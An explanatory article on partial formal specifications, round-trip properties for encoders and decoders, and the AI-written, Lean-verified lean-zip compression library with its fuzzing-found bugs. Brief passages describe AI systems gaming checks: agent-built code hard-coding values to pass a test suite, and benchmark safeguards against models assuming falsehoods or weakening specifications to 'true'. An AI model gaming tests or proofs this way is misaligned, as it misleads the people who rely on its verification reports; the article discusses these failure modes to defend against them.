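# Partial formal specifications for AI-written software: what they rule out and what they leave open

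## Specifications, proofs and programs written by AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets its specification. The specification, which has to be written first, is a precise statement of what the program must do, in a logic a machine can check. The proof is written in the same logic, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows the rules of that logic.

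The idea is old, but for most of its history it took too much work for ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of a famous success, the seL4 operating-system kernel. As of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a proof language, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

Language models can now write such proofs, and they also write so much code that people struggle to read it all. Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic the figure is 90%, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Both figures are the companies' own, and nobody has measured the share across the industry.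 Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the productivity gain never reached the finished software. Machine-checkable proofs are one way to reduce this reviewing work, provided they prove what somebody wanted.

### What a specification permits

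A specification can be viewed as a set of pairs, each containing an input and an acceptable output. Ernst's lecture slides, *Comparing procedure specifications*, use square roots as an example. The input must be a perfect square and the output may be either root, so the set contains (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1), (4, 2), (4, −2) and so on. A program that always returns the positive root satisfies this specification, because every pair it produces is in the set. The same is true of a program that always returns the negative root or one that picks a root at random. Ernst adds that calling a program "correct" without naming a specification is meaningless, though people often do it.

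A specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what the author assumes about the input, and the postcondition is what must then hold of the output. For this square root program, the precondition is that the input is a perfect square, and the postcondition is that the output squared equals the input. If an input breaks the precondition, the program may do anything. Ernst's example is a function that requires its input to be 0 and must return an odd number. On the input 1, it may return an even number, crash or run forever and still satisfy its specification.

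The standard teaching example is a program that sorts a list of integers, specified only by the postcondition that the output is in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives a similar program, a loop that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on. The postcondition is therefore a partial specification, one that programs with different behaviour can all satisfy.

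The repair is a clause about the elements. The University of Maryland's *Sorting*, from a course on verified programming, does it by counting: for every integer k, the output must contain k exactly as many times as the input does. In other words, the output is a rearrangement (a permutation) of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) puts both requirements into one formula, which defines what it means for a function f to sort:

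∀ l, permutation (f l) l ∧ IsSorted (f l)

Under this specification, the output f l must be a permutation of l in ascending order for every list l. For integers, this leaves exactly one acceptable output per input, because the smallest element must come first, the next smallest second, and so on. The specification is therefore complete, in the sense that every program satisfying it returns the same output, whether it uses insertion sort or heap sort.

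Those two clauses are enough only for some data, however. *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a programming language with a language model in its compiler, requires a proof that the ordering is total before it treats sorting as having a single result. Integers meet this requirement, but employees sorted by age do not, because two people aged 40 can appear in either order. Keeping such ties in their original order requires a third clause.

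The second clause is also easy to write slightly too loosely. The quicksort chapter in the *Case Study* for F*, another language for verified programming, requires only that the output have the same members as the input, regardless of how many times each appears. For the list [2, 1, 2], this specification accepts the correct output, [1, 2, 2], but also [1, 2] and [1, 1, 2]. The tutorial describes it as "intentionally a bit weak".

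### Stronger and weaker specifications

The three versions of the sorting specification differ in strength. MIT's *Reading 5* (2026) defines a specification S2 as stronger than S1 if the programs that satisfy S2 are a strict subset of those that satisfy S1. It suggests imagining every possible program as a point in a space, and each specification as a region of that space. The region for "in increasing order" is enormous and includes the empty-list program. Adding "same members" shrinks the region and excludes that program. Also requiring the same count of each member shrinks it to the programs that sort correctly.

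Tightening the postcondition makes a specification stronger. Loosening the precondition does too, because the program then has to behave well on more inputs. In an example from MIT, a function looks up a value in an array and returns its position. Suppose the precondition is that the value occurs exactly once. Relaxing that to "at least once" strengthens the specification, because a program that crashes on repeated values no longer satisfies it. Also requiring the function to return the lowest matching position makes the specification stronger still.

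Some pairs have no order. Take a version with no precondition, which returns any matching position, or −1 if there is none. It covers more inputs than the lowest-position version but asks for less when a value repeats, so neither is stronger than the other. If R stands for a precondition and E for a postcondition, Ernst's test comes down to one line. S2 is at least as strong as S1 when

(R2 ⇒ E2) ⇒ (R1 ⇒ E1)

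holds for every input and output.

A stronger specification is not always better. The strongest possible postcondition is "false", which no output can meet, and Ernst calls such a specification so strong as to be useless. Authors also leave room on purpose. If a caller doesn't care which matching position a search returns, a specification that permits any of them lets the programmer switch to a faster search later without breaking anything. A specification is strong enough if its author would accept every program it permits, including those the author never considered.

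### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

Programmers usually check whether a program meets its specification by running it on some inputs. This catches many mistakes but usually can't rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. There are 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit integers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real programs take longer inputs than that. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, notes that programs can pass their unit tests and still contain off-by-one errors.

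A fixed set of tests is also a weaker check when an AI system is working to pass it, because the system can write code that works only on those tests. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of a C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks, which contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite but will not work in general.

A proof covers every input that meets the precondition. It can do this in a finite text because of induction, and insertion sort shows how. The program sets aside the first element, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first element where it belongs. The University of Maryland's proof that the output is in order has two ingredients:

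- The empty list is in order.
- Inserting an element into an ordered list gives an ordered list.

So if the program handles every list of length n, it also handles every list of length n + 1. Since it handles the empty list, it handles lists of every length. A similar argument covers the counts, because inserting x raises the count of x by one and leaves every other count unchanged. Neither argument requires running the program.

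Tests still have one advantage over proofs, which is that they can reveal errors the specification allows. The empty-list program has a valid proof that its output is always in increasing order, but a person who runs it once on [3, 1, 2] will see that something is wrong.

### From a stated property to a checked program

Three languages are common in this work. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The user builds a proof in steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. In Dafny, preconditions and postconditions are part of the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that they hold. Verus brings the same approach to Rust, a language popular for systems software.

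For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in these languages and asked AI models to write programs that provably meet them. One task is to add two binary numbers, each represented as a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first.

People, in this case the benchmark's designers, supply the specification. The function takes two lists and returns one. The precondition is that both inputs contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the output also contains only 0s and 1s, and that its value as a number is the sum of the two input values. The designers leave the program and its proof blank, marking each gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry".

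The AI model then fills in both blanks. Before the proof checker runs, a script looks for attempts to bypass the checking, such as an instruction to assume something false, from which anything can be proved. The model also cannot edit the specification, since otherwise it could replace the postcondition with "true" and prove that. The task is done if the checker accepts the file; otherwise the error messages go back to the model, which can change the program, the proof or both. It gets up to five attempts on most tasks.

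Even this small specification is partial. It allows 3 to be represented as either [1, 1] or [1, 1, 0, 0], because zeros at the high end do not change the value.

In 2025 at least one of the models that Bursuc and colleagues tried succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Later work has used harder tasks. *WybeCoder* (2026) includes an AI-written heap sort in Lean, proved against both clauses of the sorting specification, and *Vero* (2026) gives coding agents entire Lean repositories to write and prove. *Vero* credits an agent only when it proves every specification in a repository, partly because a missing proof can mean either that the agent wrote a correct program but failed to find the proof, or that the program violates the specification and no proof exists.

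An accepted proof has no such ambiguity, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann calls proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because if a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. De Moura, who created Lean, puts the AI outside the "trust boundary". Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, is a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit, and independent versions in other languages serve as a cross-check. This protects against a malicious AI as well as a careless one. Users must still trust some things, including the checker itself and, for Dafny and Verus, a far larger solver. How much this matters is debated.

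### Why the property is still the person's job

The checker compares a program with a specification, not with what the person had in mind, so it will pass a program that meets the wrong specification. Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to shift to writing the right specification as proofs become easier to produce.

Ordinary requests are often more ambiguous than they seem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps a single 2, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. Each reading has a precise specification and a provably correct program, and only the user can say which was meant.

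Even after a reading is settled, the formula may not capture it. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. It requires that everything in the result appear in both arrays and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But the empty list always satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the common elements to be in the result. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixes this. The first attempt at sorting had the same flaw, but here specialists missed it while looking for exactly that kind of fault. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their own successful results by hand, they also found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak.

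A complete specification for sorting needs only one extra clause, but one for a large program may have to describe every detail of every output, in a document so long that it has mistakes of its own. People therefore often choose a short property that they can read and be sure they want. A popular choice for software that stores or sends data is the round-trip property, decode(encode(x)) = x for every message x, which fits on one line and leaves the encoded form almost entirely unspecified.

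## How a round-trip property constrains an encoder and a decoder

An encoder turns a message into a string that a computer can store or send, and a decoder turns the string back into the message. Run-length encoding, a simple way to compress text, replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count. Its encoder turns "aaab" into (a, 3), (b, 1), and its decoder expands that back into "aaab". The round-trip property, decode(encode(x)) = x, requires that decoding an encoded message return the original, for every message x.

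A decoder can also return an error, since many strings are not valid codes. The property rules out errors on any string the encoder produces, because an error does not equal x.

The round-trip property prevents two different messages from sharing a code. If encode(x) = encode(y), decoding both sides gives x = y. *Ethereum's Recursive Length Prefix in ACL2* (Coglio, 2020), which verifies a data format used by the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gives this proof in a footnote. The property therefore rules out any encoder that loses information. For example, if an encoder turns capital letters into small ones, "Polish" and "polish" get the same code, and no decoder can return the right word for both.

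The property also fixes part of the decoder. Each string that the encoder can produce is the code of exactly one message, and the decoder must return that message. On strings outside the encoder's range, the decoder can return an error or any message, because the equation applies the decoder only to the encoder's output.

If people are going to send whole texts, the round-trip property has to cover whole texts, not just single letters. Carlsson and Rönning (2022), in *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, give the example of a code that represents a as 10, b as 100 and c as 0. Each letter decodes correctly on its own, but 100 could mean either b or ac. A code avoids this ambiguity if no codeword is the beginning of another, and Coglio proves in a separate theorem that Ethereum's format has this property.

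### Counting the pairs that remain

A small example shows how much freedom the property leaves. Suppose there are four messages, A to D, and eight codewords, 000 to 111. For each codeword, the decoder returns one of the four messages or an error.

With no property to satisfy, the encoder can give each message any of the eight codewords, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 encoders. The decoder has five possible results for each codeword, so there are 5⁸ = 390,625 decoders and 1.6 billion encoder-decoder pairs.

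The round-trip property requires the encoder to give the four messages different codewords, which leaves 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 encoders. Each encoder determines the decoder's results on the four codewords it uses. The decoder can return any of the five results on each of the four unused codewords, so 5⁴ = 625 decoders remain for each encoder. In total, 1,680 × 625 = 1,050,000 pairs satisfy the property, or 0.066% of all pairs.

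Once a programmer has chosen an encoder, 625 decoders still satisfy the round-trip property. They agree on every codeword the encoder produces and differ only on the four unused ones. One returns an error on all four, and another returns A on all four.

With larger formats, the round-trip property can leave the decoder far less constrained. If messages are one byte long and codewords are two bytes long, there are 256 messages and 65,536 codewords. For a given encoder, the property fixes the decoder's output on 256 codewords and leaves it free on the other 99.6%. The number of decoders that satisfy the property with that encoder has about 157,000 digits.

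This freedom remains whenever there are spare codewords, and designers often create them on purpose. Delaware, Suriyakarn and colleagues (2018), whose tool *Narcissus* generates encoders and decoders together with proofs, describe a home sensor that sends packets with a fixed 16-bit version number, so only one of the 65,536 possible values in that position is valid.

### The second law

A second law goes in the opposite direction. For every string y that the decoder accepts,

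encode(decode(y)) = y

Together with the round-trip property, the second law means that the encoder fully determines the decoder. Suppose the decoder accepts a string y outside the encoder's range and returns the message x. The second law then requires encode(x) = y, which contradicts the assumption that y is outside the range. So the decoder must return an error on every string outside the range. In the small example, each encoder now has exactly one decoder, and 1,680 pairs remain.

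| Requirement | Pairs that satisfy it | Decoders left for one encoder with four different codewords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600,000,000 | 390,625 |
| Round-trip property only | 1,050,000 | 625 |
| Second law only | 54,416 | 16 |
| Both | 1,680 | 1 |

The second law excludes more encoder-decoder pairs than the round-trip property does, but it is of little use alone because a decoder that rejects every string satisfies it with any encoder.

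Coglio's work on Ethereum shows a mistake that the second law catches. Ethereum's format encodes a single byte below 128 as itself, so the byte 5 has the code [5]. The codes for other short strings start with an extra byte, equal to 128 plus the length of the string. By that rule [129, 5] could also represent the byte 5, but the format does not allow it. Coglio's first decoder accepted such codes, and he discovered this only when he failed to prove the second law. The round-trip property would still have held, because the encoder never produces these codes. Sample code on Ethereum's wiki and some existing implementations had the same fault. Coglio gives the example of a database that uses the codes as keys and so could store one item several times.

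*VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verified decoder for a message format used in 4G and 5G networks. It uses "non-ambiguity" for the round-trip property's guarantee that a code stands for only one message, and "non-malleability" for the second law's guarantee that a message has only one valid code. Non-malleability matters most in security software. In *EverParse*, Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues prove both properties for the decoders that their tool generates, and say that cryptographic message authentication depends on them. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents a newer library, also with proofs of non-malleability.

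### Formats with several codes for one message

Many useful formats break the second law by design. In a small example from *Accurate Programming* (2011), an encoder writes whole numbers as lists of binary digits and represents 0 by the empty list. The decoder returns 0 for the empty list and for any list of zeros, such as [0] or [0, 0]. After six successful tests, a testing tool found that the list [0] breaks the second law.

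Compression formats are the most important case. Deflate, the format behind gzip and zip files, lets a compressor replace repeated text with an instruction to copy something that came earlier. *An implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak and Hofmann, 2016) uses the word "ananas" as an example. A compressor can write out all six letters, or it can write "an", then an instruction to go back two characters and copy three, and then "s". The instruction produces "ana", and Deflate allows it to copy the last "a" from the one it has just written. Both versions decompress to "ananas", so the second law would require encode("ananas") to equal both, which is impossible.

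The designers of Deflate had good reason to permit this. Finding the best places to copy from takes time, so gzip offers nine settings that trade speed for smaller files, and the program Zopfli is slower still but makes even smaller ones. The same decompressor can decode them all. A decompressor could satisfy the second law by rejecting everything except the output of one particular compressor, but then it would be useless for files made by any other.

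Formats that grow over time have a related problem. A phone with older software must accept 5G messages from newer equipment and skip any fields it does not recognise. If it re-encodes such a message, the result lacks those fields and so differs from the original string. Zhou and colleagues count more than 500 places in the 5G definitions that leave room for such additions. Their decoder sets a flag when it decodes a message from a different version. They prove the second law for messages without the flag and a weaker law for the rest, roughly that the encoder can encode whatever the decoder returned.

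*Accurate Programming* suggests a different weakening, encode(decode(encode(x))) = encode(x). This follows from applying the encoder to both sides of the round-trip property, so it adds no constraint beyond that property.

Writing down the format itself is a more useful replacement. Delaware and colleagues define a format as a set of pairs, each containing a message and a string that may represent it. For simple formats, this is the same idea as Ernst's sets of inputs and acceptable outputs. The encoder must produce one of the permitted strings for its message, and the decoder must return the right message for every permitted string. One version of their sensor packet has a byte reserved for future use. The encoder sets this byte to zero, but the decoder accepts all 256 values because another manufacturer's encoder may write something else.

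To apply this approach to the small example, suppose the format uses the first two bits of each codeword to identify the message and the third as padding. All eight codewords now represent a message, so only one decoder is correct. The encoder can choose either of two codewords for each of the four messages, which gives 2⁴ = 16 correct encoders, all of which work with that decoder. However, somebody has to describe the whole format in logic, which takes far more than one line for Deflate.

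### How testers have used the property

Most programmers who use the round-trip property test it without proving it. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool that tests a property on 100 random inputs. One of the paper's first examples is an inverse property, that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. This method, called property-based testing, has since spread to dozens of programming languages.

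Inverse properties suit random testing because the tester only has to compare the final result with the input, and does not need to know the right output. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, points out that a test which predicts the result of reversing a random list has to contain a second program for reversing lists. Writing the second program takes effort, and it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

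*The Encode/Decode invariant*, an article from the makers of the Python testing tool Hypothesis, tests a run-length encoder taken from a public collection of code samples. The test immediately fails because the encoder crashes on the empty string. The article then deletes the line that resets the count when the character changes. The encoder now gives the 0 in "110" the count left over from the two 1s, so the decoded text is "1100".

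The same method has found bugs in widely used software. Hypothesis lists two in the version-control system Mercurial and three in the web browser Qutebrowser, which could have caused users to lose data. *PBT-Bench* (2026) mentions that the data-encoding library cbor2 lost the sign of a time zone and that a date library failed to read back a date in the year 31. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) has an AI agent look for bugs in Python packages, and the agent's instructions include decode(encode(x)) = x as a "high-value" pattern.

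Liu (2023), in *Exploring Round-trip Properties in Property-based Testing*, planted bugs in a printer and a parser for a small programming language. The printer acts as the encoder, turning a program's internal structure into text, and the parser acts as the decoder, reading the text back. The round-trip test often caught a bug in fewer than 20 trials. With a simpler source of random inputs, the test failed even on the correct version, so its seemingly better results were misleading. The random programs included variables with empty names, which no parser would accept, so the property needed a precondition to exclude them.

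A precondition can easily exclude too much. Liu considered testing only programs whose printed text the parser could read. With that precondition, if a faulty printer wrote "nil" in place of "not", the parser would reject the text and the test would discard the case that reveals the bug.

Proofs need preconditions as well. In another version of the sensor packet, Delaware and colleagues store the length of a list in one byte, so a list of 256 measurements would have a recorded length of 0. Random tests would miss this unless they included a list that long. The proof fails until the user adds the precondition that the list has fewer than 256 elements.

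Some theorems only require the round trip to work "if encoding succeeds". This condition is sensible because most encoders have some limit, but an encoder that always fails satisfies such a theorem. If the decoder also always fails, the pair satisfies the second law too. Coglio avoids this by defining exactly when encoding fails, which happens only for data of 2⁶⁴ bytes or more.

### Wrong programs that satisfy the property

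If messages are already strings, the easiest way to satisfy the round-trip property is to have both the encoder and the decoder return their input unchanged. This pair also satisfies the second law, and a proof takes one step. The pair is worthless as a compressor because it never saves any space, but neither law requires it to.

Hughes makes the same point about reversing lists. A "reverse" function that returns its input unchanged passes the test of reversing twice, while an ordinary test that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1] catches it at once. Claessen and Hughes give two other laws that do settle the matter. One is that reversing a list with a single element leaves it alone. The other concerns joining two lists, written ++:

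reverse(xs ++ ys) = reverse(ys) ++ reverse(xs)

By these laws, reversing [1, 2] means reversing [2] and [1] separately and joining the results in that order, which gives [2, 1]. The same steps work for a list of any length, so only a true reverse function satisfies both laws. The inverse property also allows other functions because, unlike these laws, it doesn't describe the output of a single call.

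A wrapper program can also give any compressor and decompressor the round-trip property without fixing their bugs, provided that they always finish. The wrapper compresses the message, decompresses the result and compares it with the original. If they match, it sends the compressed version with a label saying so; otherwise, it sends the original message with a different label. The proof has one case for each label and doesn't depend on how the compressor works. Senjak and Hofmann report that people often raise this as an objection to verifying compression software at all. They reply that it works well on one kind of computer, but that an archive may have to remain readable in 50 years, when no machine can run the old decompressor. Reading it then would require a precise description of the format.

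Carlsson and Rönning used this construction for their own compressor, with the labels "Compressed: " and "Uncompressed: ". Their decoder checks only for "Compressed: ". If that label is missing, the decoder drops the first 14 characters, the length of "Uncompressed: ", and returns the rest. It will therefore accept any 14 characters in place of "Uncompressed: ", as long as they do not begin with "Compressed: ". The round-trip property permits this because the encoder's output always begins with one of the two labels.

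Mistakes in the encoder and the decoder can also cancel out. Suppose a standard assigns 000, 001, 010 and 011 to the messages A, B, C and D, and a programmer swaps the codes for B and C in both programs. Every message still decodes correctly, but a decoder that follows the standard will read this encoder's B as C. There are 1,680 ways to assign different three-bit codewords to the four messages. Each can pass the round trip with a matching decoder, but only one follows the standard. Such mistakes are easy to make when one author writes both programs from the same misreading of the standard.

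Carlsson and Rönning's compressor is a real example of an encoder that passes a round-trip test but does not produce valid Deflate. Deflate stores some values with the most significant bit first and others with the least significant bit first, but their compressor always puts the most significant bit first. Deflate also requires a varying number of filler bits before an uncompressed block, and theirs always writes five. They built the same deviations into the decompressor so that the two would work together. In a test on 1,000 random inputs, the built-in round-trip comparison succeeded every time, and the program compressed ordinary files about as well as zip. Carlsson and Rönning knew about the deviations and blamed a lack of time.

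Senjak and Hofmann went further and proved their compressor and decompressor correct against a full description of Deflate. To their knowledge, nobody had verified such a pair before. AI has since written a compression library, lean-zip, with a proved round trip. Senjak and Hofmann had to translate the published English standard into logic, and an early version of their translation contained a mistake about one of the codes. They acknowledge that if the final version were also wrong somewhere, it would still describe a lossless format, and their decompressor would still recover what their compressor had encoded. So they also tested their software against zlib, a widely used Deflate library, and found the two compatible.

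## An AI-written compression library with a proved round trip

Senjak and Hofmann wrote their proofs about Deflate by hand. In February 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, asked Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, to do much the same job by converting the C library zlib into Lean and proving that the new version worked. The resulting library, lean-zip, is worth examining because its proofs are public and somebody later spent a weekend trying to break it.

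### How Claude built it

De Moura describes four steps in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation of the format. That version then passed zlib's existing tests. The third step was to prove theorems about it, including the round trip for raw Deflate and for its two common wrappers, zlib and gzip. The last step, unfinished when de Moura wrote, was a faster version with a proof that it always gives the same results as the readable one. Any theorem about the readable version would then hold for the faster one, so nobody would have to repeat the hard proofs.

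The work was less automatic than some accounts suggest. De Moura describes "minimal human guidance", and slides from the Lean project in June use the word "autonomously". *Why Lean?* (2026) examines the repository and counts about 660 AI sessions and 653 accepted changes between 19 February and 22 April. It credits a human expert with deciding what to prove and diagnosing the deeper failures. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, says the conversion itself took about a week, so most of the two months probably went on later proofs, repairs and better handling of malformed files.

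Proving took far more work than programming. Claude needed 4 sessions to write the decompressor and 25 to prove it correct, and the compressor and the round-trip proofs took about 80. Some finished proofs were fragile because they relied on an automatic simplification step whose behaviour changes as Lean's library grows. Removing about 129 uses of that step took 30 separate changes. Pant puts the proof at 32,000 lines, while *Why Lean?* reports 20,606 lines in 42 specification files; the two counts presumably cover different files.

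### Reading the theorem

With its function names shortened, the main theorem is that for every data and level,

size(data) < 1024 × 1024 × 1024 ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok data

In the theorem, "data" means any sequence of bytes, including text, photographs, random noise and files designed to confuse the compressor. The "level" is an 8-bit setting that trades speed for smaller files. The theorem covers all 256 values, although the library's documentation mentions only 0 to 9. These settings use four methods: storing the data uncompressed, using the code table that Deflate provides, searching more thoroughly for repeated text, and building a new table to suit the data. The proof handles each method separately.

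The "ok" on the right-hand side means decompression succeeds. The theorem does not require a higher level to produce a smaller file, or any level to compress at all.

The remaining clause is a precondition that the data be smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes). Pant's talk notes that the round-trip requirement, when stated in plain language, has no such limit.

There are two explanations for the limit. De Moura calls it a by-product of how the AI built the proof. Lean requires evidence that a recursive function will stop, and programmers often supply it by giving the function a counter, known as fuel, that falls by one at each step. At zero, the function stops even if it hasn't finished its work. Proving a theorem about such a function requires showing that it finishes before the fuel runs out, and Claude chose a limit on the input that made this provable. De Moura thinks a human engineer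 would probably have removed the limit. *Why Lean?* instead describes it as a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. On this account, the decompressor won't produce more than a set amount of output.

The later history favours the second explanation, at least for the newer code. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) still had the fixed limit on 8 May. In the June slides from Lean, the caller sets the decompressor's maximum output size, and the precondition is that the data be no larger than this maximum. No proof could remove that condition, because a decompressor with a maximum of 1,000 bytes can't return 2,000. The change also helps users, because the original theorem allowed lean-zip to compress a 2 GiB backup without an error and then refuse to restore it.

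The theorem covers only the Lean functions. According to its README, *lean-zip* also has bindings to the original C code, and the proof gives no guarantee for programs that call those bindings.

### Whether the decompressor follows the published format

The main theorem does not mention Deflate, so on its own it would allow the kind of matching deviations that Carlsson and Rönning built into their compressor and decompressor. The proof behind it goes further. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for AI agents whose theorem names match lean-zip's, explains how the pieces fit together. At the centre is a second, much simpler decoder, which works on a list of single bits and serves as a definition of what a Deflate string means. For each compression method, the argument has four parts:

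1. A theorem describes the bits that the compressor writes, and the simple decoder turns those bits back into the original data.
2. Files consist of whole bytes, so the compressor fills up the last byte with zeros. If the content takes b bits, it adds (8 − b mod 8) mod 8 of them. Content of 13 bits needs 3 more, and no content needs more than 7.
3. Adding bits after the end of the content doesn't change what the simple decoder returns, and the decoder leaves the added bits unread. The filler therefore cannot alter the message, and neither can the checksum that follows it in a gzip file.
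4. The real decompressor keeps track of a position in an array of bytes and an offset within the current byte. At every step, it reads the same bits as the simple decoder would.

*Why Lean?* picks out the fourth part as especially valuable, because off-by-one mistakes in this bookkeeping are among the hardest to find by testing.

The repository has many supporting theorems. One is that no codeword is the beginning of another, for every valid code table. Another is that the codewords always fit in the available space. A codeword of n bits uses 1/2ⁿ of that space, so lengths of 1, 2 and 2 fill it exactly (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1), while lengths of 1, 1 and 2 would need 1.25 times the space. The checksum theorems give a way to compute the checksum of two joined pieces from the checksum of the first piece and the contents of the second. The proof of the gzip round trip uses about 15 such theorems.

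The proofs therefore connect the decompressor to lean-zip's own specification of Deflate. That specification, like Senjak and Hofmann's, could still differ from the published standard, so it needs testing. Senjak (2018) tested his on the Canterbury Corpus, a collection of files for comparing compressors. For lean-zip, the main evidence is that it passed zlib's tests. Decompressing even one file compressed by the C library would expose a mistake like Carlsson and Rönning's reversed bits.

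### An attempt to break it

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported the results of fuzzing lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The experimenter gave the job to a Claude agent, but first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation from the code, because an agent that knew the code was verified might have given up early. The experimenter also removed the C bindings, so that only Lean code remained.

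Claude ran 16 fuzzers against six parts of the library, including gzip decompression, raw Deflate and the extraction of ZIP and tar archives. It compiled versions of the program that report an error as soon as the code touches memory it shouldn't. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known security holes in zlib. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours, and four inputs crashed it.

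None of the crashes came from a memory error in lean-zip's own code. The tools found no out-of-bounds array access, no use of freed memory, and no undefined behaviour. C implementations of zlib have had such errors for decades. Claude, which had not seen the proofs, called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

The absence of memory errors is probably due more to Lean itself than to the round-trip theorem. Ordinary Lean code cannot read past the end of an array, even if nobody has proved a theorem about it. The archive reader had no theorems, and the fuzzers found no memory errors in its Lean code either. Fuzzers that watch for crashes also don't detect when a decompressor returns the wrong byte without crashing, which is what the round-trip theorem rules out. So the 105 million executions are good evidence about crashes and memory errors, but they barely test the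 theorem.

### The two bugs

The crashes came from two bugs, both in code that the proofs do not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* compares this result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. In that study, random testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

The first bug was in the archive reader. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. The reader requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive could list a compressed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory and crash. This is a denial of service, in which an attacker can stop the program but not take it over. The ordinary unzip tool checks the number before requesting memory.

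A round-trip theorem for archives would not have prevented this, because it would cover only archives that lean-zip makes, and those contain the right sizes. Preventing it would have required a proof that the reader never requests more bytes than the file has left, whatever the archive contains. A programmer could have made that limit a precondition of the function that reads from files. Lean would then have rejected the archive reader until somebody added the missing check.

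The second bug was more serious, and it was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. It does the addition in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

n + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and read the file into them as if there were room for n bytes. Whatever didn't fit overwrote other data. This kind of buffer overflow can sometimes let an attacker take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP archive could trigger the overflow through the same unchecked size. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that point.

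No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out this bug, because all such theorems assume that the runtime works. Ruling it out would take a proof that the C++ function, for every n, either reserves at least n + 24 bytes or fails. However, proving the missing theorem about archive sizes would have prevented a ZIP file from triggering the overflow in lean-zip, since no real file has 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes left to read, but it would not have protected other Lean programs.

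Lean's developers fixed the runtime on 14 April 2026, three days after the most recent version the experiment had found vulnerable. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), the faulty code now reports an out-of-memory error. The developers also added checks to similar calculations, so that any future overflow would crash the program instead of overwriting data. *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) records the same fix for the older version.

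It is less clear whether the crash in the archive reader was fixed. *Why Lean?* reports that the project closed dozens of gaps in its handling of ZIP files and increased its collection of malformed test files from 12 to 47, but it lists this crash only among the bugs that fuzzing found and mentions no fix. The README, *lean-zip*, had already acknowledged two other weaknesses. Decompressing a file piece by piece had no built-in limit on the output, and another user of the same machine could change where a file ended up during extraction.

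### A decoding table proved in 20 minutes

In July 2026 the programmer Adam Langley tried something similar on a smaller scale. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on his blog, describes a decompressor he built in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format that he expects to replace gzip. He had no compressor, so he had no round trip to prove, and he looked instead at a table the decompressor uses to turn bits into symbols.

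Each row of the table contains a symbol, a number of bits to read and a base number. The decompressor outputs the symbol, reads that many bits, adds their value to the base number and moves to the row with the resulting number. Langley gives an example with 16 rows, numbered 0 to 15. The rare symbol D has only one row, with four bits to read, which can lead to any of the 16. The more common symbol B has five rows, with one or two bits to read in each. They lead to rows 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, so they cover every row exactly once. B therefore takes about 1.68 bits on average, the ideal for a symbol with a probability of 5/16, even though the decompressor reads a whole number of bits at each row.

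A compressed file contains only the probabilities, and the decompressor builds the table from them. Langley's theorem applies whenever the table-building function returns a table, and it has four parts:

1. The table has 2ᵃ rows, where a is the accuracy setting.
2. Each symbol has the number of rows that its probability calls for.
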